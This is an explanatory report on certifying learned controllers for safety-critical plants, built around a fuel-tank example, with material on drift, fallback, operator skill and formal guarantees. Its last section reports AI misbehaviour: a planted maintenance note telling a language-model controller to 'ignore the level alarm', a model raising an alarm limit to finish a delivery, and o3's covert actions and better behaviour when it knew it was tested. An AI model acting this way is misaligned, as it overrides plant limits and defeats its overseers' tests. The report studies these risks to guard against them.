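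A new fuel grade seems a smaller change but can be more dangerous. Some gauges calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank, which depends on the fuel's density. Suppose all the tank's gauges work this way and are calibrated for 750 kg per cubic metre, but a refinery sends petrol with a density of 735. Every gauge now reads 2% low. When the petrol reaches the rim at 15.00 m, the gauges read 14.70 m, so the cut-off at 14.83 m never trips. Comparing the gauges with each other doesn't reveal the error because they all share it. Comparing them with the flow meter doesn't reveal it in time either, because the difference reaches the 30 cm limit only when the tank is full.

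The delivery would also pass the envelope's product check, which requires only that the product be petrol. The envelope should have stated a density range. Before accepting the new grade, the depot has to recalibrate every gauge, check the level with a tape, and run a few fills at the lowered target used in the original trial. If the recalibration went wrong, such a fill would stop at about 11.22 m instead of 11.00 m, and the tape measurement would show the error long before a spill.

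Retraining the network restarts the count of failure-free hours and leaves the new version without a certificate. The depot can run version 3.2 in shadow mode while version 3.1 keeps filling the tank, then repeat the two supervised stages of the original trial. The advisory stage tested the operators more than the network, so the depot could probably skip it. Even so, the repeat takes 175 deliveries, or 21 months. A depot that retrained every winter would never return to on-call operation, so the depot should retrain only when the benefit justifies the wait.

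| Change | Test | Trial | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model of gauge | Calibration; simulated freeze | None | Unchanged |
| Gauge with an 8 cm error | New limits; repeated proof; simulated freeze | None | Amended limits |
| Lighter petrol | Recalibration of every gauge; check with a tape | A few fills at the lowered target | Amended product |
| Valve closes in 6 minutes instead of 4 | New cut-off level; corrected simulator | A few fills at the lowered target | Amended cut-off |
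| Security update to the control computer | Handovers, cut-off and timing | None, if the commands on recorded data are identical | Amended software version |
| On-call operator moves to another site | Timed takeover drill | On-call stage again | Amended takeover time |
| Retrained network | All tests of the network | Shadow, lowered target, supervised, on-call | New |

### Detecting drift

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, so the depot also has to monitor the controller. A network produces a command for any set of readings, however little they resemble its training. Checking each reading separately isn't enough, because a controller that learned to slow down near the top may have trained many times at 13.80 m and many times at full flow, but never at both at once. The depot can divide the tank level, from 2.00 to 14.00 m, into 24 bands and the flow into 5, and count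 the simulated minutes of training in each of the 120 combinations. The PID loop takes over when the tank enters a combination with very little training. A plant with dozens of measurements has too many combinations for this method and needs a statistical measure of how unusual the readings are.

Slow drift is harder to see. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance warns that models may become less accurate when they receive data unlike their training data or when the production process changes. It recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs and setting thresholds at which the plant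 returns to a system without AI. One of its monitoring examples uses statistical process control, which flags results outside their normal range of variation.

The depot could apply this method to the difference between the predicted and actual level at the end of each fill. Suppose this error normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the errors in different fills are independent, the average over 25 fills has a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 0.6 cm, would go off by chance about once in 370 checks. A worn valve that added 1 cm to every fill would go unnoticed in a single fill, but it would almost certainly trigger the alarm on the 25-fill average.

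CISA also advises comparing the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. If a check raises a false alarm on 1 fill in 100 and only 1 fill in 1,000 has a real fault, operators will see about ten false alarms for each real one and will probably start to ignore the alarms.

### When the shutdown acts too often

The count that matters most for the permit is the number of demands on the independent shutdown. Suppose the safety case assumes one a year and the shutdown has to act four times. If demands arrive at random, the chance of four or more is

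P(4 or more) = 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) = 0.019

or about 2%. This is not the probability that the controller is still fine. It means that a controller as good as the safety case assumed would have such a bad year about once in 53 years.

| Demands in 12 months | Chance of at least this many | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Find the cause |
| 2 | 26% | Look for a cause common to both |
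| 3 | 8% | Outside assessor reviews the record |
| 4 | 2% | Stop the controller; restart under supervision once engineers know the cause |

The depot shouldn't wait for the fourth demand if the first has an obvious and repeatable cause. If the shutdown fails even once when needed, filling should stop immediately.

An alarm set at four demands a year also often misses a real increase. If the true rate has tripled to three a year, the chance of four or more in a given year is only 35%. An owner with twenty such tanks will also get false alarms, because even if every tank's true rate is still one a year, there is a 32% chance that at least one tank reaches four in a given year. The threshold also has to match the assumed rate. The tank's main calculation allowed only 0.088 demands a year, and at that rate the chance of even two in a year is about 0.4%.

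Common events give earlier warning than rare ones. If control normally passes to the PID loop twice a month, six handovers in one month are about as unlikely as four demands on the shutdown in a year.

### The ARC proposal

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes that permission should shrink automatically when its conditions lapse. The September preprint concerns robots in places such as warehouses and care homes, and is presented as a proposal for testing, not an established certification system. Eide and Holt's company, Wybe Labs, wrote two of the three schemes that ARC combines. Under ARC, each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site, at an autonomy level from A0 (remote control by a person) to A5 (no supervision or limits). No robot can currently qualify for A5, because Eide and Holt think the available evidence can't support it.

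ARC also caps the autonomy level according to how the system learns:

| How the system learns | Highest level in ARC | Roughly equivalent level for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: no learning after approval | A4, limited high autonomy | Unattended |
| Gated: only tested, numbered releases change its behaviour | A4 | Unattended |
| On site: learns from its own work | A3, conditional autonomy | On-call |
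| Fleet: learns from other robots' work | A2, supervised task autonomy, unless each site controls its own updates | Supervised |

The order makes sense because a bad fleet update could reach every site at once. Giving gated systems the same cap as frozen ones is reasonable only if each release is supported by its own evidence. The cap for on-site learning looks generous, since the controller running after three months may be quite different from the one that was approved. European aviation's proposed bar on continued learning in safety-related systems is stricter.

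A robot qualifies for A3 in a care home after at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved serious incident. It must also follow its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated these numbers. The intervention limit allows one intervention in 400 hours, and a robot whose true intervention rate is three times the limit would still meet it about 20% of the time.

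If performance later falls below the required standard, the permission is automatically suspended and drops one level. A near miss or minor injury also suspends it, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it. The wording is unclear about whether a suspended robot stops working or continues at the lower level. This matters because the lower level usually relies more on people.

### Operators who have lost practice

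Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps operators in practice, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same argument to AI agents. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which people who have lost the skill to take over also become less likely to try.

Recent measurements are consistent with this, though they don't establish the cause. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancer. After clinics introduced AI to help find these growths, doctors working without it found them in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The doctors may have lost skill, but differences in patients or effort could also explain the drop. In a test of 126 airline pilots,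 recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. Other simulator research found that pilots retain manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If the same is true of the tank's operators, they will remember how to close the valve but may struggle to work out which gauge is wrong.

New staff may never learn the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a study in which school students with unrestricted AI did better in practice but worse in exams taken without it. An operator hired after the tank went unattended would be in a similar position.

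A better controller can make this worse. In Gan and Gan's economic model, an organisation chooses how much human practice to pay for alongside an automated checker. With the best checker, it detects 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% with the weakest. But it then stops paying for routine practice, so when the checker first fails, its staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% with the weakest checker. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements from a real plant.

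### Is automatic demotion safe?

Suppose the tank's controller has deteriorated and causes four demands a year on a shutdown that fails once in 880 demands. With nobody to intervene, the tank would overflow about once in 220 years. If demotion brings in an operator who stops nine errors in ten, it would overflow about once in 2,200 years. But if the operator stops only 21.5% of errors, it would overflow about once in 280 years, so the tank would be hardly any safer even though the permit recorded a safer level of autonomy.

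Demotion can also fail because too few people are available to supervise. If a fault in a shared network demotes twenty unattended tanks to supervised operation on the same night, the company needs twenty people to watch them. The conditions that trigger demotion, such as a hard winter, may also be when manual control is most difficult.

Dropping to a lower level is therefore safe if the machine that takes over can protect the tank by itself. The inlet should close first, and filling should restart at the lower level only when an operator with recent practice is present. This delays deliveries, which is acceptable for a petrol tank. A waterworks or power grid can't stop, so it needs either a fallback controller that is good enough to work alone or a practised crew on every shift. An automatic stop is still better than leaving the decision to managers, who have commercial reasons to keep going,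 but people should decide when to restart.

Gan and Gan describe two rules that keep people in practice. A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter to stay active, and otherwise has to complete 40 supervised hours before returning. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. If the depot has six operators and each must fill the tank by hand once a quarter, 24 deliveries a year will be manual, or about one in four. People make errors when they fill by hand, so the depot should keep the cut-off in service and stop these fills well below the top.

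Routine fills don't give practice with faults, so counting them doesn't show that anyone has kept the skill. The depot also needs drills in which a simulated gauge freezes and the checking program gives no warning. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. At the tank, that could mean measuring the level with a tape. Under the rule from the advisory trial, the depot needs 29 successful drills in a row, or about five per operator each year. The result is an average, so it could hide an operator who has fallen behind.

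A promise to retrain operators after a controller is demoted is not enough. In Gan and Gan's model, if staff lose 10% of their ability each month and new training takes four months to help, the organisation has to start with 37% more ability than it needs. Out-of-practice operators can at least become more cautious. If staff in the model raise false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, their detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. A depot could tell its operators to close the inlet whenever they are in doubt, since a needless closure does little harm.

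The permit should also set minimum staffing. If a company has four practised operators available, no more than four of its tanks may restart under continuous supervision, and the others stay shut.

### Suspension after a cyberattack

A clean operating record is not evidence that a controller can withstand an attack, because the reliability calculation based on it assumes that failures occur at random, whereas an attacker can choose the night when the tank is nearly full. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate AI data, models and software to produce wrong results or bypass safety measures. It doesn't list grounds for suspending a permit in its guidance, but it asks owners to plan for bypassing or replacing the AI and to include attacks on it in their incident plans.

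A depot should suspend the controller on reasonable suspicion of tampering, without waiting for a dangerous command. Grounds could include a program file that doesn't match the certified version, an unexplained login to the control network, missing logs, or signs that someone has altered the training data. The usual fallback, the PID loop, may not be safe in these cases. If it runs on the same computer or gets its readings from the same network, the attacker may control it too, so the inlet should close through wiring separate from that network. Operators should check the level by hand, because their screens may be wrong.

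Before restarting, the depot has to restore what CISA calls a known good state, which may mean going back further than the last backup. If someone could have altered the training data since March, every version trained since then is suspect, even if its file matches the certificate.

### How California suspended Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked but ran her over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The vehicle wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact,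 but the vehicle was already pulling over.

The vehicle was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", the car industry's term for a stable stop. It caused the further harm on the way because it had not detected the woman underneath. A plant's safe state needs the same scrutiny, including how the plant reaches it. Closing the tank's inlet is safe even when the exact level is unknown, but closing it too fast could cause a damaging pressure surge in the pipeline.

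Cruise met its state regulator, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown at that meeting ended when the vehicle first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the vehicle had then moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise's investigation found that internet problems were partly to blame, but also that staff had not raised the dragging themselves. Koopman notes that more than 100 people at the company knew about it by the time of such meetings.

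Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written report to the federal road safety regulator. In 2024 it admitted providing a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, immediately and with no end date. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both unsafe performance and misrepresentation as grounds. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the staged permits let the regulator return the company to a stage where a person could intervene.

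Koopman judges that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, even though permission was granted in stages. Its vehicles had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews, and in August one collided with a fire engine, after which the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Running fewer vehicles lowered the chance of a crash but did not change how each vehicle would respond to one. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. He seems to be right about the dragging, since a driver who had felt the collision would probably not have driven on. Cruise's managers kept the fleet running after the crash, which its chief executive called an extremely rare event.

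The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that companies must test cars for 50,000 miles at each phase, first with a safety driver and then without, and must prepare a safety case. The department can now restrict how many cars a company runs, where and how fast they drive, and the weather they drive in. Companies must also report system failures and hard braking. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety, because 50,000 miles without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 17,000 miles.

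Wider reporting duties still depend on the company reporting honestly. For the tank, the regulator could require the control system to send its readings, commands and alarms automatically to a record that the depot can't edit. An inspector could then see what happened after the first stop without asking for the rest of the recording.

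## What would justify unattended operation

A regulator can return a failing controller to supervised operation only if someone is available to supervise it. The safety argument for unattended operation has to work without that person from the start. A depot that wants to fill its tank unattended must show that equipment can do everything it relied on the operator to do, and that someone is still accountable for the result.

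### What has to replace the operator

The on-call operator at the tank detects faults, diagnoses them, brings the tank back to normal and takes responsibility.

**Detection.** The checking program compares two gauges and a flow meter, so it finds only the kinds of fault its designers thought of. An operator walking past might also smell petrol or hear a pump straining. Vapour detectors in the bund can detect some of what the operator would notice. During the trial, the depot should record every problem that someone noticed by chance, because each one points to a missing sensor.

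**Diagnosis.** An operator works out which gauge is wrong. Equipment at the tank can skip this step, because closing the inlet is the right response to almost any fault. At other plants, the right response depends on the cause. Low pressure in a water main may mean a burst pipe, which calls for closing a valve, or it may mean firefighters are drawing water, in which case closing the valve could be disastrous.

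**Recovery.** After the inlet closes, the tank has to stay safe until people arrive, perhaps the next morning. They then find the cause and decide whether to restart.

**Responsibility.** A program can't hold a permit or answer to a court. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems makes it less clear whether designers, operators or owners are responsible. The depot should therefore name a manager who accepts the safety case and has authority to stop the controller, even if that manager doesn't watch any fills.

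The safety case then has to prove six claims without counting on anyone to step in:

1. The controller acts only inside its operating envelope.
2. Equipment detects dangerous faults while there is still time to act.
3. The automatic response keeps the plant safe for as long as people may take to arrive.
4. No single fault, maintenance error or attack disables both the controller and its protection.
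5. The remaining risk meets the target for small accidents and for disasters.
6. The program and the plant are still the ones that the evidence describes.

### When stopping is the harm

The third claim is much easier to prove for a tank or a train than for a power grid or a water supply. A tank can sit for days with its inlet closed, but a town can't go that long without water.

Suppose a learned controller doses chlorine at a waterworks, and a separate monitor stops the supply when the chlorine reading is out of range. The dosing goes wrong once in ten years, but the monitor's sensor gives two false readings a year. Over ten years, the monitor stops the supply 21 times, 20 of them unnecessarily. These unnecessary stops would only delay deliveries at the tank, but they could leave hospitals and fire hydrants in the town without water. The designers can't solve this by making the monitor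 more cautious, because that would add false stops.

Stopping a water system is safe only while its stored supply lasts. If a reservoir holds 12 hours' supply, the town keeps its water through an 8-hour repair, but a 20-hour repair leaves it without water for 8 hours. A power grid has far less storage, and its generation has to match demand from second to second.

On a grid, shutdowns that each protect one piece of equipment can together cause a blackout. When a generator disconnects to avoid damage, the others have to carry its load and may disconnect too. Mathematical safety layers are also harder to apply to a grid than to the tank. A filter can reduce the tank's flow a little at a time, but grid actions come in discrete combinations, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes.

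Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that nobody can safely disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. A grid as a whole has no such state, so its backup has to keep it running, if only at a reduced level. This is degraded operation, and it has to guarantee several things:

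- It supplies hospitals, water pumps and other essential users at a stated minimum, and cuts off the rest in a planned order.
- It can take over from any condition in which the learned controller may leave the plant.
- It works without the learned controller's computers, data and communication links.
- It lasts as long as the repair, and can reconnect customers without causing a second failure.

Proving this requires many hours of running the fallback controller. Suppose the waterworks switches to it four times a year, for 24 hours each time, and the town tolerates one loss of supply in a century from a fallback failure. The fallback runs for 9,600 hours in a century, so it may fail no more than once per 9,600 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 28,800 failure-free hours, which would take 300 years if the fallback ran only when needed, but about ten if the waterworks deliberately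 used it one day in three.

When the fallback runs that often, the waterworks loses part of the savings from the learned controller. Most of those runs also fall on ordinary days. A real handover is more likely during a storm or a cyberattack, so the waterworks has to test those conditions separately.

### Should autonomy stay bounded?

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that autonomy in critical infrastructure should be limited and overseen by people, and that the amount of oversight should depend on the task. They would let machines act alone to balance electrical load within milliseconds. In steady operation, a person would supervise and be able to take over. When operators restore or reconfigure a network, a person would approve each important action. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits.

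Sharma and Pursiainen mainly argue that the worst events are surprises. A controller learns from data or simulations, which contain only events that someone has recorded or imagined. They regard surprise as a permanent feature of connected infrastructure, so they don't expect better AI to remove it. A person can notice that a situation no longer fits the procedures and can improvise.

That is a good reason to distrust the controller, but it doesn't show that a person would do better. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress, information overload and bias also impair human judgement in a crisis, and they don't measure how often operators save a plant. At Buncefield, petrol kept flowing into a tank for two and a half hours after its gauge stuck, while staff were on duty. The argument is more convincing for a power grid, where an emergency can last for hours and someone may have to decide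 which district loses power.

People can also exercise control before and after a fill. If the depot's manager sets the operating envelope, approves each version and decides when to restart, people are in command even though nobody watches the tank fill. Bounded autonomy therefore allows unattended filling, but it gives much less scope for unattended operation to a controller that decides how to restore power to a city.

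The ARC proposal for robots is also less restrictive than it first appears, because the tank would need only the second-highest level. Eide and Holt deliberately define no route to the highest level. This avoids inventing a threshold without evidence, but it also means developers don't know what evidence would be enough.

For grids, some designers are trying to make human judgement more useful instead of removing it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It gives operators evidence for and against several options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. That should help with decisions that take minutes, but not with faults that develop in a fraction of a second.

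The argument for removing people is strongest when a fault develops too quickly for them to stop it. Counting an operator as a safeguard in such cases can even make a depot's tank less safe, if the depot buys a cheaper shutdown system as a result.

If a fault leaves an operator too little time to react, the depot should give the operator no credit for handling it, but that doesn't show that the equipment is good enough. Designers can also cause the shortage of time. A controller that fills the tank to 14.90 m instead of 14.00 m leaves a tenth of the time to prevent an overfill. Before accepting that no human could react, a regulator should ask why the plant has so little margin.

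### Can a mathematical guarantee earn permission?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of safety-critical AI provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the plant behaves, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the controller meets the specification in every case the model allows, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

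For the tank, the model could assume that the level rises by at most 3 cm a minute, the gauge is wrong by at most 5 cm and the valve closes within 4 minutes. The specification could require the level to stay below 15.00 m. The verifier could be a reachability program like the one that checked the two-unit network.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give this assurance, because they sample only some situations and conditions change afterwards. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but it isn't evidence that a proof can replace generous safety margins and inspections, because bridge engineers use those too.

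A more persuasive advantage is that a guarantee has explicit assumptions that people can check. An inspector can time the valve, even though nobody can inspect every response of a large network. The developer can also limit the guarantee to a short period, after which the controller stops or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another. At the tank, each approval could cover an hour of filling.

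Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He notes that engineers proved the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain faults, but had no proof that the lander would touch down safely. About half of Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

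*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it includes everything the real system might do. For example, a model that assumes nobody is drawing petrol off overestimates how fast the level rises. The paper also recommends adding run-time monitoring and a backup controller.

This works well for the tank's level, where one equation covers almost everything that matters. It works less well for faults that the model leaves out, such as a frozen gauge, so the tank still needs its independent cut-off. A grid model would also have to cover weather, neighbouring grids and thousands of machines owned by other people.

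Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach just replaces one problem with another, because someone must still show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. But the approach is still worthwhile if the new problem is easier, as it is for the valve, though for a grid it may be just as hard.

#### The Safeguarded AI programme

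Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is developing this approach in a £59 million programme, but has shifted its focus away from physical plants. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised ones. He also widened the toolkit's purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software and hardware.

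According to the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a planned second round of funding for physical applications will not go ahead. Existing projects will run to completion, and the applications work now concentrates on cybersecurity. One of the programme's power projects deals with coordinating many small users and producers of electricity. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* says that grid operators are not adopting groups of learned controllers for this job because the controllers lack safety guarantees.

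In her May 2026 thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, current director Ammann treats closed-loop control of physical systems as a later goal. It would involve certifying the main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. Ammann warns that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She considers trained certificate functions more promising, because a small program can check them even when they are hard to find.

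The programme changed direction because of the pace of AI and the threat of cyberattacks, so the change does not show that guarantees for physical plants are impossible. But neither ARIA nor Ammann reports a certified learned controller running a physical plant. The best result Ammann cites is for software. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Similar software could protect the tank's cut-off from tampering, whatever controls the flow.

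### Safer than a human, or safe enough?

A safety case also needs a standard for acceptable safety. The depot could show that the controller is at least as safe as a human operator, or that it meets an absolute target such as at most one overfill in 10,000 years.

Comparing the controller with human operators can justify an improvement that a strict absolute target would block. If people now cause ten accidents a year and a controller would cause five, refusing the controller allows five avoidable accidents a year. But the depot has to decide which human to compare it with. A practised operator with a good alarm is much safer than a tired one with a stuck gauge, and few depots have enough records to measure how safe either is.

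An average can also hide a change in the kind of accident. Suppose that, across all the fuel depots in a country, human and learned control compare as follows:

| | Human operators | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Minor accidents, with one injury each | 20 a year | 5 a year |
| Disasters, with 500 injuries each | 1 in 100 years | 3 in 100 years |
| Average injuries | 25 a year | 20 a year |

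The average falls by a fifth, although disasters become three times as likely. Early results would make the controllers look even better. They have a 74% chance of avoiding a disaster in their first ten years, in which case the record would show about 50 injuries, compared with about 200 for human operators over ten disaster-free years.

This could happen because a network may handle routine work better than people do but respond badly to a rare event. Shared software makes the problem worse because one fault can cause many failures at once. A company whose 500 tanks each just meet the overfill target can expect one overfill every 20 years if the tanks fail independently. If a shared fault always makes ten tanks overflow on the same night, the company can expect such a night every 200 years. The average overfill rate per tank is the same, but ten simultaneous fires could overwhelm the fire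 service.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a better standard, the societal risk curve, which limits how often accidents of each size may happen. They also think society should choose these limits through collective deliberation, since the people who live next to a depot bear a risk that its owner profits from.

For unattended operation, the regulator should use an absolute limit for each size of accident, including accidents at several sites at once. It can then use a comparison with human operators as a second check. The regulator should require a very good explanation for any controller that meets the limits but causes more disasters than the people it replaces.

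### The tank's safety case

By the end of its trial, the example depot has 225 closed-loop deliveries, or two and a quarter years of operation. Even if the controller never had a dangerous failure, this supports only a rate below 3 / 2.25 = 1.33 demands on the cut-off a year. To keep overfills to one in 10,000 years, the cut-off may fail on

0.0001 / 1.33 = 0.000075, or about 1 demand in 13,300

The planned cut-off, which fails once in 880 demands, is not good enough. The depot could pool its record with those of comparable tanks until the combined record reaches 34 plant-years. It could also install a second cut-off with its own gauge and valve. If the two failed independently, both would fail on about one demand in 770,000.

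The two cut-offs won't be fully independent, though. If 6% of one cut-off's failures also disable the other, both fail on about one demand in 14,400, which only just meets the target. If the share is 10%, the tank overflows about once in 6,500 years, which misses the target.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The controller causes no more than 1.33 demands a year | 225 closed-loop deliveries of one version without a dangerous failure; every intervention reconstructed | Few difficult fills |
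| Equipment closes the inlet when readings become unreliable | Simulated gauge, meter and data faults at different levels | Covers only faults that someone listed |
| Each cut-off fails no more than once in 880 demands | Test closures; failure records for the gauge and valve | Records from other sites may not match this one |
| **Weakest link: no more than 6% of one cut-off's failures also disable the other** | Different types of gauge; separate valves, power supplies and maintenance staff | Almost impossible to measure |
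| A closed inlet is safe without a call to the dispatcher | Pressure test with the pipeline company | Repeat after changes to the pipeline |
| The tank stays shut until someone inspects it | Tests of the latch, including after a power cut | Someone could bypass the latch |
| The program and limits are the certified ones | Automatic check before each delivery; a log that the depot can't edit | An attacker may alter the check |
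| Someone answers for the result | Named manager with authority to stop the controller | The manager may be under pressure to keep filling |

The claim about shared failures is the weakest part of the argument because the depot can't test it directly. To support the 6% limit from records with 95% confidence, it would need about 50 failures of one cut-off, none of them shared with the other. At one failure per 880 tests, that would take about 44,000 tests, so the depot has to rely mainly on good design and a careful search for shared causes.

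The search for faults that could disable both of the tank's cut-offs has to include human mistakes. The switch at Buncefield was out of action because nobody had fitted a padlock. If the same technician makes the same mistake on both cut-offs, the second adds no protection, so unattended operation still depends on the people who maintain the equipment. Two technicians could each service one cut-off, and a third could test both before the next delivery by tripping them with the controller disconnected.

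An assessor could reasonably accept this case for one tank if the search for shared causes is convincing and the first year has no surprises. The same case would not justify unattended control of a waterworks, because it relies throughout on closing the inlet.

### General-purpose models as controllers

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can attempt almost any task described to it. Researchers already propose using such models on power grids. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) cites Grid-Agent, a group of language-model agents for grid control, and TwinGridShield, a method for authorising such agents' actions at run time.

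A general-purpose model is much harder to certify than a narrow network. The tank's two-unit network takes one reading and returns one flow, so an analyst can calculate all its possible commands. A language model may also read maintenance notes and messages, and nobody can list in advance every one it might receive. A note to "ignore the level alarm during today's test" might still affect the model's commands a week later. If the model has tools for writing programs or changing settings, it can act outside its task, for example by raising an alarm limit to finish a delivery.

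Tests are also less informative because the model may recognise them. A failure-free trial is good evidence only if the controller behaves the same way afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing can't easily rule out a system that detects the test environment and changes its behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of this problem. Special training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%, but the model also behaved better when it was aware of being tested, so part of the improvement might not carry over to real use. The tests used artificial situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages don't predict how often a plant controller would fail.

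Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 tests from 2025 are closer to plant control, because they measure whether models stay within a robot's physical limits. According to Eide and Holt, every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Newer models may do better, but Eide and Holt give no failure rate from the later version of the tests that Google DeepMind included in its July 2026 release of Gemini Robotics 2. They propose a limit of 15% before a care-home robot starts a provisional trial, whereas the limit for the tank's controller in the main calculation is about one dangerous failure in 1,140 deliveries.

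The independent cut-offs could still protect a tank controlled by a general-purpose model, provided the model's only connection to the plant is a number for the requested flow. If the model can reach the cut-offs' settings or the maintenance records, the cut-offs are no longer independent. Even with only that one connection, the depot would struggle to show how often the model would trigger the cut-offs.

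It is safer to have such a model design the controller than act as the controller. Ammann's programme plans to have AI agents write programs and proofs that a small, trusted checker can verify, so nobody has to trust the agents blindly. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. For the tank, a model could write a short flow controller and a proof of the tank's maximum level. Engineers would check the proof's assumptions, test the program and install it without the model.
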